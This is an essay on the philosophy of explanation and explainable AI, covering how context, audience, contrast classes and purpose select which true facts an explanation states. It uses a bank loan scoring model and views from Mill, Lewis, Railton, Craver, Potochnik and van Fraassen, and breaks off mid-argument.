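# Explanation as a filter of facts: how explainer, explainee, medium and purpose select what gets said

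## What does it mean to call an explanation a filter of facts?

An explanation is an answer that helps somebody understand why something happened, how it works or what would have changed it. Philosophers ask what makes an answer explanatory, and psychologists study how people choose and judge explanations. Computer scientists have been trying since the expert systems of the 1980s to build programs that can explain their own results, in a field called explainable AI. All of them face the practical difficulty that any event has more true facts behind it than anyone could state, so whoever explains it passes on a few and drops the rest.

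On the filter view, explaining is mostly selecting which facts to state. An explanation consists of the few true statements, out of all those available to the explainer, that suit the explainer, the explainee, the question, the medium and the purpose.

The phrase comes from AI research. In *Explainable AI*, an introduction to a workshop, Goebel, Chander and colleagues (2018) suggest thinking of an explanation as "a filter on facts in a context". They give the idea one line and no argument, citing *Evaluating Explanations by Cognitive Value* by Chander and Srinivasan (2018). Chander and Srinivasan were concerned that most methods for explaining AI served AI engineers, so they compared what several methods would offer a business owner who wanted to sell more.

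Several lines of research describe this idea, mostly without using the phrase. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They settle for one or two causes out of a sometimes infinite number, and explainers choose causes by considering what they think the other person already believes. In philosophy, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that the audience's background knowledge and interests help explain why people exchange explanations at all. Engineers who write requirements for self-explaining machines consider much the same factors. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something,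 in a context and with a goal.

### A pool, a choice and a wording

The view comes apart into a pool of facts, a choice among them and a wording of what the explainer chose. The *pool of facts* is the set of true statements available to the explainer. Goebel and colleagues describe a system in which all of this is visible. A neural network learns to identify chains of biological interactions that lead to disease. The factors that most influenced its result then pick out part of a large graph of linked facts, which its builders assembled from public medical research, and known biological constraints cut that part down further. The user sees a single path, with every step linked to medical texts that support it. Here the graph is the pool, the influence factors and constraints make the choice, and the annotated path is the wording. (Wording in this sense includes pictures and charts.)

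Choosing facts is hard to separate from wording them. Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow (2020), in *Defining Explanation in an AI Context*, imagine a patient who asks why a system recommended a treatment, when the system had found that it worked for other patients with the same symptoms. A novice gets the answer that the treatment has worked before, while an expert gets the answer that it will probably succeed because the patient is more than 70% similar to an earlier one who responded to it. The expert's answer includes a figure that the novice's lacks, so the two differ in facts as well as wording, although Verma and colleagues present them as the same logic conveyed in different ways.

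The question "Why is that car red?" illustrates well the choice of which facts to give. Besold and Uckelman (2018) put it to an imaginary bystander in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, then list five answers and give a setting for each.

- In a school physics lesson, while the class watches cars drive by: because it reflects light with wavelengths of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres.
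- During a police search for a blue car with a certain number plate, when the car turns out to be red: because someone painted it red.
- In a repair shop with an order to turn red cars blue: because no one painted it blue.
- At a dealership, about the red version of a model that is usually blue: because red is its owner's favourite colour.
- In a conversation about the new car of someone who usually prefers other colours: because the dealer had only red ones.

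The physics answer would still be true if given to the police officer, but it would not help the officer find out what happened to the car. This example illustrates the filter view, but it has a small flaw. The owner at the dealership loves red and the owner in the conversation usually avoids it, so they cannot be the same person, and changing the setting changes the available facts as well as which ones are chosen. A stronger example would keep the facts fixed and vary only the context, as the loan example below does.

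Besold and Uckelman also set a looser standard of truth than the filter view does. For them, a reason explains if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They point to the twentieth-century models of the atom, which gained explanatory power even as later models replaced earlier ones. Saying that Zeus throws thunderbolts also answers a question and guides action, but it is too far from the truth to be a good explanation of thunder. A defender of the filter view can probably accommodate the atomic models by adding to the pool of facts the true statement that a model predicts well within certain limits. But a teacher who then leaves out the limits, perhaps for good reason, has said something false.

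### Who explains what to whom

Most of the remaining terms apply to an example from Leue and colleagues. Bob orders a coffee from a smart coffee machine, gets none after several attempts and gives up. Later, an app on his phone notifies him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself.

The *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining, is the failed order. The *explanans*, what somebody says to explain it, is that the machine was cleaning itself. The app is the *explainer* and Bob is the *explainee*. The *medium* is the form and channel of the explanation, with its limits on length, time and vocabulary. Here it is a phone notification with room for a sentence or so. The *purpose* is what the explanation should make possible for either side. Bob learns that he can try again later, and the manufacturer perhaps keeps a customer. The question, explainer, explainee, medium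 and purpose make up the *context*. Leue and colleagues use that word more broadly, to include the surroundings and the time of day.

The word "explanation" can refer to an activity or to its result. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying methods of explainable AI, finds both meanings across philosophy and the social sciences, where an explanation can be a process of constructing and selecting information or a product that addresses a question. Leue and colleagues likewise treat explaining as a social process, in which information passes both ways until the need is met well enough, and a single explanation as one contribution to that process. For example, Bob might reply by asking when the cleaning will finish.

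The distinction matters because different processes can produce the same explanans. The app may have read the machine's log, or it may send the message about cleaning whenever an order fails, and this time the message happened to be true. Bob cannot tell from the message which of these happened.

### The refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model with three inputs. It gives 1 point for every thousand of yearly income, takes away 1 point for every thousand of debt and adds 4 points for every year in the current job:

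score = income − debt + 4 × years in the job

The bank approves any application that scores 40 or more. One applicant earns 40 thousand, owes 20 thousand and has been in her job for 1 year. Her score is 40 − 20 + 4 = 24, so the bank refuses her.

The pool of facts behind the refusal includes the scoring rule, her three inputs and the threshold. It also includes how the rule was made (say the bank's analysts fitted the weights to its records of past loans) and who chose it (say the credit committee, which also set the threshold at 40). Three people might ask about the refusal, and these facts are the same for all of them.

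The applicant wants to know whether the bank has her figures right and what would get her a loan. She needs her inputs, the threshold, and either the weights or something that follows from them. An income of 56 thousand, a debt of 4 thousand or five years in the job would each have brought her score to exactly 40, with the other two inputs unchanged. The history of the weights won't help her reapply in the spring.

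An engineer investigating a complaint about wrong refusals needs the rule as the program runs it, the inputs it received and the running total (40, then 20, then 24), to compare them with the specification. The engineer does not need the minutes of the credit committee.

A regulator wants to know whether the bank should use this rule at all, so one applicant's income hardly matters. The regulator needs to know which past loans the analysts used, who approved the result, and whether giving 4 points for every year in a job shuts out young workers, who cannot have held a job for long. The regulator may also ask why the bank refused this applicant rather than another. The alternatives the asker has in mind form the *contrast class* of the question.

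Explainers can still have different facts to choose from. A clerk whose screen shows only the total and the verdict has just those two facts, and can't give the applicant what she needs however skillfully the clerk chooses between them.

The metaphor is also slightly wrong, because a filter lets through what was already there, and no file at the bank contains the sentence "an income of 56 thousand would have been enough". Somebody has to derive it from the rule, the inputs and the threshold. The metaphor still works if the pool of facts includes whatever the explainer can work out, but then the pool is enormous. Counting only whole thousands and whole years, this applicant has 45 ways to gain exactly 16 points by earning more, owing less, staying longer in her job or some mixture of these. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) uses its own example of a bank loan program to make the same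 point, that the complete set of such statements for one decision may well be more than a person can grasp. The explainer therefore has to choose among them even when the model is simple enough to run in one's head.

### When a program writes the letter

If a program writes the refusal letters, its *designer* set most of the context before this applicant asked anything. The designer is whoever builds or configures an explaining system, such as the employee who decides that every letter must give one reason in under twenty words.

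Such a letter is usually a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that a system produces after the output and separately from the computation that gave it. Leue and colleagues define the term by timing alone, so they count Bob's notification as post-hoc because it arrives after the failure. The separateness matters more here, because a program that only writes letters can misdescribe what the scoring program did.

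One common kind of post-hoc explanation is the *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which models how people come to understand explanations, gives the example of a loan applicant whose income is $5,000 below the threshold and who would be approved if it rose to $50,000. At the bank above, a similar letter telling the applicant that her income is 16 thousand below the threshold would be false, because the threshold applies to the score and there is no minimum income. An accurate letter would also have to say that her debt and her years in the job stay as they are.

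Another kind is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. An example is a heatmap laid over a photograph, with the brightest colours on the pixels that counted most towards the label "chihuahua". Many such methods need a *baseline*, a reference case to compare the actual case with. The baseline might be an all-black image for a photograph, or an average applicant for a loan.

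An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reports what the model did, and *plausible* to the extent that the explainee finds it convincing. An applicant on a low wage would readily believe that her income was the problem, even if the model never used it. Verma and colleagues trace faithfulness to computer scientists, who want explanations to match the model closely, and plausibility to philosophers, for whom whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on whether the recipient accepts it. Their own definition requires both.

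### Three ways to fail

Suppose the bank writes to tell the applicant that it requires an income of at least 50 thousand. This explanation fails because it states something false. Anyone with access to the model can catch the error by entering an applicant with an income of 45 thousand, no debt and no time in the job, who scores 45 and gets the loan.

Now suppose the letter tells her that she scored 24 and needed 40. This is true, but it omits a fact she needs, because she can't tell whether paying off a thousand of debt would gain her one point or ten. Besold and Uckelman describe a case with even less information, in which the bank replies that the algorithm returned a "no". They compare it to telling a child "Because I said so" when the child asks for a second piece of candy. How much is missing depends on the explainee. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021) gives the example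 of a computer that needs a restart. An ordinary user needs to know only that a system application has malfunctioned, but a developer who has to fix the fault needs to know which application it was and that more than 40 documents were open.

Omitting a fact can mislead the explainee as well as leave her uninformed. *Adequate and fair explanations* describes a loan applicant who would have got the loan on her actual salary if she had been white. An explanation can meet some formal conditions on counterfactuals and still mislead her. It takes a further constraint to force the bank to disclose the role race played in the decision.

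An explanation can also answer the wrong question. The applicant asks what she could change by the spring, and the bank sends two accurate pages on how its analysts fitted the weights to past loans. The pages contain none of the facts she needs. The bank could fix the letter with the bare score by adding a sentence or two, but more pages about the fitting won't help her, so here it has to go back to what she asked.

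A fact that the explainee cannot read, such as a weight in a complicated formula, counts as missing for her. Leue and colleagues prefer to list presentation as a separate requirement, alongside content and correctness. This is more useful to a designer, who then knows to rewrite the unreadable sentence instead of adding another.

Comparing the letter with the model reveals only the false statement. Finding a missing fact or a misread question requires knowing who the applicant is and what she wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether those two are failures to explain at all. On the *ontic view*, facts in the world do the explaining, and context affects only how people report them. The scoring rule and the applicant's figures then explain the refusal whatever the bank writes, and the two pages on fitting are a poor choice of what to tell her. On the *pragmatic view*, what counts as an explanation,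 or as a good one, depends on context. Besold and Uckelman take the pragmatic view. They say the algorithm's "no" may be a reason for the refusal but in most cases does not explain it to the person who asked.

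## Is choosing the facts part of explaining, or only part of telling?

Behind the disagreement between the ontic and pragmatic views lies an older question about whether there is any principled way to single out one of an event's many causes. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the full set of conditions that had to come together to produce it. He saw no scientific basis for calling one of them the cause and the rest mere conditions.

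Mill calls the way people choose which cause to name "capricious". When a man falls from a ladder and dies, people say he died because his foot slipped and leave out his weight, without which the slip would have been harmless. When a stone sinks in water, a speaker may name as the cause the earth, the stone's being near enough for the earth's pull to prevail, or its being denser than water. People even name absences, as when they say an army was surprised "because the sentinel was off his post", although his absence did not create the enemy.

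Mill's own examples suggest that we select facts for regular reasons, which concern the explainee and the purpose, as the filter view holds. He says we omit a condition because the other person will understand it anyway or because our purpose can do without it. People who want to hold a chairman responsible for a law call his casting vote the cause, though it counted for no more than any other vote in favour. The philosopher Germund Hesslow later replied to Mill that the choice follows from the comparison the asker has in mind. Mill denied that such reasons have any place in science, and much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

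### The whole explanation and its parts

David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Suppose a car crash was caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, and the full history includes even the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis thinks that three people who blame the tyre, the drink and the driver's upbringing can all accept the same history but differ over which part of it matters most for some inquiry.

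Information about a causal history need not name a cause. "Just coincidence" is informative when someone asks why a CIA man was present at a sudden death, because it rules out a plot. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive virtue" gives a little information, because he rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give people a real sedative. At the other extreme, what Lewis calls the whole explanation is the whole truth about the causal history, which nobody could ever know or convey.

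Lewis then lists seven ways to explain badly. The information may be false, too thin, or right only by luck, like the coffee machine's message if the app sends it after every failed order. The explainee may already know it, may want a different sort of information, or may find it too jumbled or unconvincing to take in. The explainer may also fail to correct her earlier mistakes. Most of these faults depend on the explainee, but Lewis denies that they reveal anything specific to explanation, because the same list would apply to telling someone about Melbourne's rail and tram network. He concludes, "There is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation." A visitor who asks how to reach the beach needs to hear about only two lines, but that doesn't make the network itself depend on the visitor.

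*Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton 1981) presents a similar picture, with laws and mechanisms added to the causes. Railton's *ideal explanatory text* for an event contains every link in the network that led to it, the mechanisms at each level of detail, and derivations of all the laws involved. The text is infinite if time had no beginning or can be divided without end. Scientists try to become able to write any part of such a text, rather than all of it. They divide the work, so a chemist can ignore where her reagents came from while a cosmologist studies that.

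Actual explanations convey parts of the ideal text. For Railton, a statement carries explanatory information to the extent that it would help someone who had not seen the text answer questions about it. Statements therefore fall on a continuum, with no sharp line between explanations and everything else. Saying that a muon (a short-lived particle) decayed because it was unstable ranks fairly low, though it does rule out a collision. Saying that a blue lobster is the result of a rare random mutation ranks higher, because it identifies the process and roughly how probable the result was. Saying that a weed sprayed with herbicide had a 5% chance of lasting 24 hours, and by chance lasted, ranks higher still.

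On Railton's continuum, even someone who says that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long has explained something, because they have answered a question about the text. Railton considers counting only information about the text's content, but that would exclude too much, since it helps to learn that a text is probabilistic in form. He therefore tolerates the trivial case as an explanation of very low degree. His measure also relies on a fixed imaginary reader, who understands every concept in the text and knows none of its details. The measure therefore doesn't vary with who is actually asking, even though few bank customers resemble that reader.

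### The case for leaving the explainee out

Defenders of the ontic view hold that explanations are the facts themselves, rather than reports of them. Wesley Salmon, who named the view, distinguished it from the modal conception, on which explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, and from an epistemic conception tied to what people know or could have expected. He wrote that explanations of natural events "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them".

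Craver (2014) quotes that line with approval in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, which begins from the way people talk. A neuroscience teacher called Jon explains the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, to his class. The movement of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane also explains it, and so, in further senses, do a set of equations and Jon's mental picture. It would be odd to say that Jon and the ions explain it together. Only the ions could explain it in a world without people, and we need that sense of the word to say that some phenomena have explanations nobody has found.

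This argument is rather weak. Craver himself notes that the German verb *erklären* lacks the ambiguity, since it contains the idea of making something clear, and a fact about English is a poor guide to the nature of explanation. Fensholt, in *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, objects to the whole appeal to usage.

Craver's argument from standards is much better. Suppose Jon teaches that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse. His students may follow him and repeat this in the exam, but they will have only the illusion of understanding. True facts aren't enough for understanding either. The national anthem lets a spectator predict that the ball game is about to start, and changes in blood oxygen let a scanner operator infer that a brain region is active, but neither causes what it indicates. Explaining what is missing in these cases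 requires talking about what produces what. The explainee's satisfaction is irrelevant, as it is when a low-paid applicant readily believes that she was refused a loan because of her income.

Craver accepts that the facts are often too complicated to communicate in full, and that lecturers have to omit and simplify. He considers those topics "downstream" of the question of what explains what. Michael Strevens, another defender of the view, compares a philosopher who studies conventions of communication to an astronomer who studies how the atmosphere distorts starlight in order to see the stars more clearly.

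### Ranking explanations without an explainee

On the pragmatic view, the astronomer's comparison gets the order wrong. Peter Achinstein argued in 1983 that whether something is a good explanation depends on both the explainer and the audience. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation* (2016), agrees, and treats communication as shaping the explanation itself. Her main example is vampire bats. After a night's hunting, bats that have fed regurgitate blood for group members that have not. Suppose two teams of biologists ask why the bats share food selectively rather than not at all. One team wants to know the role of natural selection. It learns that a bat that fails to feed runs a high risk of starving, so bats that share, and receive blood in return, do better. The other team wants to know how the habit passes between generations, perhaps through genes or through young bats learning it from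 those that raise them. Both teams ask about the same behaviour and the same alternative, but an answer that satisfies one does not answer the other's question.

Lewis would count giving both teams both answers as an improvement, other things being equal, because it adds true information. Potochnik thinks it would be a worse explanation for either team, not just a longer one. Biologists who asked about selection and also received details of inheritance would conclude that the advantage of sharing depends on those details, which it doesn't.

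This is only half convincing. The false impression arises because people assume that everything in an answer is there for a reason, as they do with directions to the beach. One more sentence, saying that the advantage is the same however the bats inherit the habit, would remove that impression. Potochnik grants that the facts do not change with our interests, but says that what a speaker signals by citing them does. An opponent might add that the two teams are asking different questions in the same words. She denies this because, in her view, the teams differ over which causes interest them and not over what the bats do.

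*Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) takes the more radical position that people explain, in the first instance, a representation of a phenomenon made within a particular research programme, not the phenomenon itself. In the bank example, the engineer would be explaining an output of 24, and the regulator would be explaining one more young applicant turned away. This is a fair description of how they work, but both representations are of the same refusal and either could be wrong about it, which is the point that matters most to Craver.

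The better pragmatic argument starts from the qualities people use to rank explanations. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, lists five. Good explanations serve the explainee's interests, suit what she already knows, cite relationships that persist when conditions change, avoid needless complexity and use the right level of abstraction. In the paper's formal model, all five emerge from the assumption that explainers try to be useful.

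Stating the first two qualities requires mentioning an explainee, and simplicity depends on one too. Suppose a short circuit started a fire and was also the most noteworthy event of the year. "The short circuit caused it" is normally a better explanation than "The most noteworthy event of the year caused it", though both refer to the same event. But the second is better for someone who followed the news and never learned the term "short circuit".

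The other two qualities do not depend on the audience. If a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target, then "because it is red" is a better explanation than "because it is scarlet", because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson as well. Whether a relationship persists under changing conditions is likewise a fact about the world. Harding and colleagues may well be right that we value such facts because they are useful to us, but we can state them without saying who "we" are. The pragmatic claim therefore holds for some standards of good explanation and Craver's for others.

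### A true, complete and useless answer

The bank could respond to the refused applicant by sending her everything that led to its decision. The file would cover each step the computer took, each past loan behind the weights, how each member of the credit committee came to hold their views, and the earlier causes of all these. All of it would be true and nothing relevant would be missing, but she couldn't find anything in it to help her by the spring.

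Lewis would have to say that she has received the whole explanation, badly delivered. Craver describes a similar case, in which Jon gives an accurate lecture that baffles his students, and says that Jon's explanation is true but unsuccessfully delivered. Potochnik holds that there is no explanation unless something is at least potentially explained to somebody, so for her the file would be material the bank could use to produce explanations. Besold and Uckelman would call it a heap of reasons. Harding and colleagues count a true statement of a cause as an explanation, but they measure its goodness by how much better the explainee does with it than without it, so an answer that makes no difference scores zero.

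All these philosophers can agree about what is in the file, the applicant's predicament, and the remedy, which is to write her something shorter. They disagree mostly about the word "explanation". Hochstein points to the suggestion that it covers several distinct concepts. Lewis had already declined to settle whether a bad explanation is still an explanation, because people will gladly say either.

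The dispute is partly substantive. Lewis and Potochnik disagree about whether adding relevant truths can make an explanation worse, apart from making it harder to read. Another question is whether we can say how much explanatory information an answer contains before knowing who will receive it. One of Lewis's examples suggests we can't. A beam of light crosses a block of glass that bends light more in some places than in others. Someone might explain why it passes through a certain point by saying that the point lies on the quickest path between where the beam enters and where it leaves. Lewis doubts that this explains anything, but says that if it does, it conveys something about causes only to a person who already knows enough about how light bends to supply the missing premises.

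He could fairly reply that a tram timetable is equally useless to someone who can't read it. But then "only telling" includes a good deal of what teachers and doctors do when they explain. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Potochnik quotes, says explanations are valuable because they help finite minds manage a complex world. A being that knew every fact and every law would not need that help. This is a claim about why people want explanations, and a defender of the ontic view can accept it.

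### Facts limit, context chooses

Much of the argument so far fits a two-stage compromise in which the facts limit what an explainer may say, and context then determines what they select from it. Salmon came close to this view. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson 1993) reports his complaint that a purely pragmatic account has no room for objective relations of relevance, which he looked to Railton's ideal text to provide. Critics of Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory similarly worried that without some constraint on relevance, anything could explain anything. Harding and colleagues avoid this by requiring every "because" to cite a real cause before they consider its usefulness. In the philosophy of machine learning, Räz's *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) also allows explanations to depend on their audience to some extent, but warns that they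 lose their objectivity if they depend on it too much or stray too far from the facts.

The first stage has to keep irrelevant facts out of the pool, as well as falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that a bird guidebook can describe a species accurately without explaining anything that a biologist would want explained. At the bank, the applicant's file number is true and available to the clerk, but it is no part of why she was refused. The filter view therefore needs a test of relevance, such as whether the outcome depended on the fact, and that test has to come from a theory of what explains what.

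Context also has to settle which question is being asked before anyone can pick out the relevant facts. Answering "Why do the bats share food?" takes facts about the evolution of cooperation, while answering "Why do the bats regurgitate blood?" takes facts about anatomy, even though both questions are about the same behavior. The ontic view can accommodate this, because once the question is settled, what the outcome depended on is the same whoever asked.

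Potochnik objects that the sum of everything an event depends on doesn't show which explanations scientists should give. That is true, but the compromise uses the facts only to limit what an explanation can say. The bank's scoring rule doesn't determine what a clerk should write to this applicant, but it does rule out writing that she needs an income of at least 50 thousand.

### Explaining with things that are not true

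The filter metaphor only loosely fits facts that the explainer works out, and it fits false simplifications even less well. Physics teachers describe boxes sliding along frictionless planes, and physiologists treat the long fibre of a nerve cell as a perfect cylinder. Such planes and cylinders are not among the facts, so an explainer could not get them by selection alone.

Abstraction is the easy case, because a statement like "Some biological process produced it" follows from a detailed true account of the process, and an explainer can pass it on without the detail. Lewis treats analogies the same way: if a process resembles a familiar one, saying so gives true information about it. Railton is warier. He regards the analogy between electric charges and fluids as an aid to thought, of a kind that textbooks usually flag, but he regards the model of a gas as a collection of perfectly elastic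 spheres as a simplified account of the real process. He admits there is no sharp line between aids to thought and simplified accounts.

Idealisations like the elastic spheres are harder to accommodate because they are false. Craver answers that a model can convey true information about a nerve cell without being a true description of one. Assuming a perfect cylinder makes otherwise obscure features of the cell easier to see. He concludes that idealisation raises a question about how models refer to the world, but no special problem about explanation. Potochnik concludes nearly the opposite. She argues that idealisations help because human minds are limited, so anyone who gives idealisations a role in explanation has already accepted that explanation depends partly on the explainee.

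Besold and Uckelman reject the idea, which they attribute to Robert Nozick, that explanation is a relation that holds between things whether or not anyone knows about it. They instead require an explanation to be relevant, to give its recipient the power to act, and to be approximately true. The second condition matters most. They count an answer about wavelengths as irrelevant to someone who has no concept of a wavelength, because it gives her nothing to act on.

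They are less clear about the third condition, approximate truth. They say an explanation must meet it, yet they conclude only that Zeus and his thunderbolts are not a very good explanation. They also say that no one can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because each person's state of knowledge is private. This seems too strong in light of their own second condition, since a teacher who sets a problem after the lesson can see what the pupils can now do.

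Besold and Uckelman leave open how much truth is enough, and the bank's rule shows that this is hard to settle in general because it depends on who is asking and why. Suppose the applicant reads in a letter that the bank subtracts debt from income, in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 40. This is false because it leaves out the 4 points for every year in the job. By the letter's rule she has 20 points instead of 24, and needs 20 more instead of 16. If she finds the 20, she gets her loan, since years in a job can only add to a score. For her the letter arguably meets all three conditions, though she saves more than she needed to. But the engineer will find that it doesn't match the program's running total, and for the regulator it omits the one term that works against young applicants.

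A defender of the filter view can reasonably reply that a similar letter would be true and just as short: anyone whose income exceeds their debt by 40 thousand or more will get the loan. This follows from the scoring rule, so it belongs in the pool if the pool includes whatever the explainer can work out. Many idealisations can be repaired in the same way, as long as the explainer states the limits within which they hold.

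That requires somebody to know the limits. Physicists who worked with early models of the atom could not always have said where those models would fail, so they sometimes had no accurate qualification to pass on. The defender can say that these physicists had less of an explanation than they thought, or can join Besold and Uckelman in accepting statements that are near enough to true for the purpose. The second option fits the history of science better, but it is riskier at a bank, where the people who write the letters would usually also decide what was near enough.

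## How does the question asked decide which facts count?

A clerk who knows everything about the refused loan still has to work out what the applicant is asking, because each possible question needs different facts from the file. "Why did you refuse me?" could mean why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her and not her neighbour, or why it refused her instead of offering a smaller loan.

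### One sentence, several questions

In 1972 the philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that stressing a different word changes what a sentence conveys. Bas van Fraassen later used the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, goes through with three stresses. Stressing "Adam" asks why it was Adam who ate it, and not Eve, the serpent or a goat. Stressing "eat" asks why he ate the apple instead of throwing it away or giving it back to Eve. Stressing "apple" asks why he didn't choose a pear or a pomegranate. "He was hungry" is a reasonable answer to the second question but not to the third, because a pear would have fed him just as well.

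In a story from Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981), a prison priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery shops. His answer might help another robber choose a target, but it takes for granted that Sutton would rob something, which is what puzzles the priest.

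The contrast class also determines what an explainer may take for granted. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear already accepts that he was going to eat some fruit.

### A topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, part of his book *The Scientific Image*, built a theory on this observation. An explanation, he says, is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He identifies each question with three things:

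Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩

Pₖ is the *topic*, the statement the asker wants a reason for. X is the *contrast class*, the set containing the topic and its alternatives. R is the *relevance relation*, which specifies the sort of reason the asker wants.

Suppose someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. The topic is that this conductor is warped, and the contrast might be with another conductor or with this one keeping its shape. The asker may also want different sorts of reason: the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that made it possible (such as a strong magnetic field), or the function a warped conductor serves in the station. Van Fraassen compares two answers to why blood circulates through the body: the heart pumps it through the arteries, and it brings oxygen to the tissues.

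A *direct answer* has the form

Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A.

The statement A is the core of the answer. For the answer to be true, the topic and A must be true and every other member of the contrast class must be false. A must also bear the relation R to the topic and its contrast class, or the sentence isn't a direct answer. Van Fraassen thinks "because" adds only the claim that A bears this relation. If you ask a man what led to his getting up at seven, he can say "because" and mention the milkman's clatter. If you ask for his motive, he will say that he had no real reason, and that the clatter woke him and he got up from habit. He mentions the clatter both times, but it is the kind of reason you asked for only in the first case.

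Every why-question therefore presupposes that

- its topic is true;
- no other member of its contrast class is true;
- at least one true statement bears the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class.

These presuppositions explain why it is sometimes right to reject a question instead of answering it. Van Fraassen says that a question *arises* in a context if the theories and information accepted there (K) imply the first two presuppositions and do not rule out the third. In Salmon's example, "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" does not arise for someone who knows only that Hoffa, a union leader, disappeared. The question of why an unstable nucleus decayed at one moment rather than another also does not arise if our best theory implies that there is no reason.

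The accepted information can also change. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the book, van Fraassen mentions Kepler's demand that any theory of the heavens explain why there are exactly six planets. Newton declined to explain this. Since the discovery of Uranus, nobody has needed to, because there are more than six planets and the question's topic is therefore false.

The applicant might ask why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour. If the bank refused the neighbour too, the clerk should tell her so rather than look for a difference between them. If the clerk only cited her short time in the job, she would still believe the neighbour was approved, even if everything the clerk said about her own file was true.

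### Three tests of an answer

An answer can have the right form and still be poor. Van Fraassen offers three criteria for judging answers, although he says he is less confident in this part of the theory. The first is how probable A is, given K. The second is how strongly A favours the topic over the other members of the contrast class. The third is how A compares with other possible answers, which may be more probable, favour the topic more strongly, or make A irrelevant.

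An answer can favour the topic while making it less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes, ten of which start with a probability of 9.9% each. One of those ten occurs. Suppose the answer lowers its probability to 9% and spreads the remaining 91% evenly over the other 999. The outcome was level with nine rivals and is now about a hundred times as probable as any other, so the answer strongly favours it.

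Van Fraassen requires an answer to favour what happened over the alternatives. The fact that someone sprayed a plant with defoliant therefore does not help explain why the plant is alive, because spraying favours its being dead. Railton gave credit to a similar answer about a weed, because he asks only for information about how the event happened.

Van Fraassen illustrates his test for irrelevance with a case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A university admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Within each department the rates were about the same, but women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Suppose Janet applied to study history and was rejected. If we know only that she applied to the university, learning that she is a woman makes her rejection seem more likely. Once we know that she applied in history, her sex makes no further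 difference to her chances. Statisticians say that the department *screens off* her sex, so the department is the better answer to why she was rejected.

The second test has a difficulty, because anyone who asks why the bank refused the applicant already knows that it did. The probability of the refusal is then already 1, and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore judges answers against only part of K, leaving out the outcome. He admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to choose that part. Salmon replies that choosing it is one of the traditional problems of explanation that context was supposed to solve.

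### The tower and the shadow

Van Fraassen also wanted to explain why some explanations seem to run in only one direction. When the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, a 175-foot tower casts a shadow about 480 feet long (175 ÷ tan 20°). Someone who knows the shadow's length can calculate the tower's height just as easily. Yet the height seems to explain the shadow's length, but not the other way around.

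His answer is a short story. The narrator is having tea on a terrace in France when the shadow of a tower moves towards him, and he complains about its length. His host, an elderly chevalier, explains that he built the tower in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The tower's height, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines account for the shadow.

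That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the place where the chevalier killed a maid he had loved, after she dallied with an English brigadier. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. In her account, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower.

Van Fraassen concludes that the usual direction of explanation reflects the questions we usually ask. Salmon objects that the chevalier's earlier *desire* for a shadow that long, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height, since even a planned effect does not explain its cause.

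Salmon is right about this case. If the chevalier had miscalculated and the shadow had stopped short of the terrace, his vow would explain the tower's height just as well. But the story shows that the asker's interest matters. Someone who wants to know the tower's purpose needs to hear about the shadow, while a surveyor checking its height does not need to hear about the vow.

### Could the stars explain Kennedy's death?

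Kitcher and Salmon raised a more serious objection in 1987, that the formal theory places no restriction on R. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can pick any true statement, such as that the bank's clerk owns a canary, and define a relation whose only pair links that statement to the refusal and its contrast class. If R is that relation, "because the clerk owns a canary" is a direct answer to a why-question about the loan.

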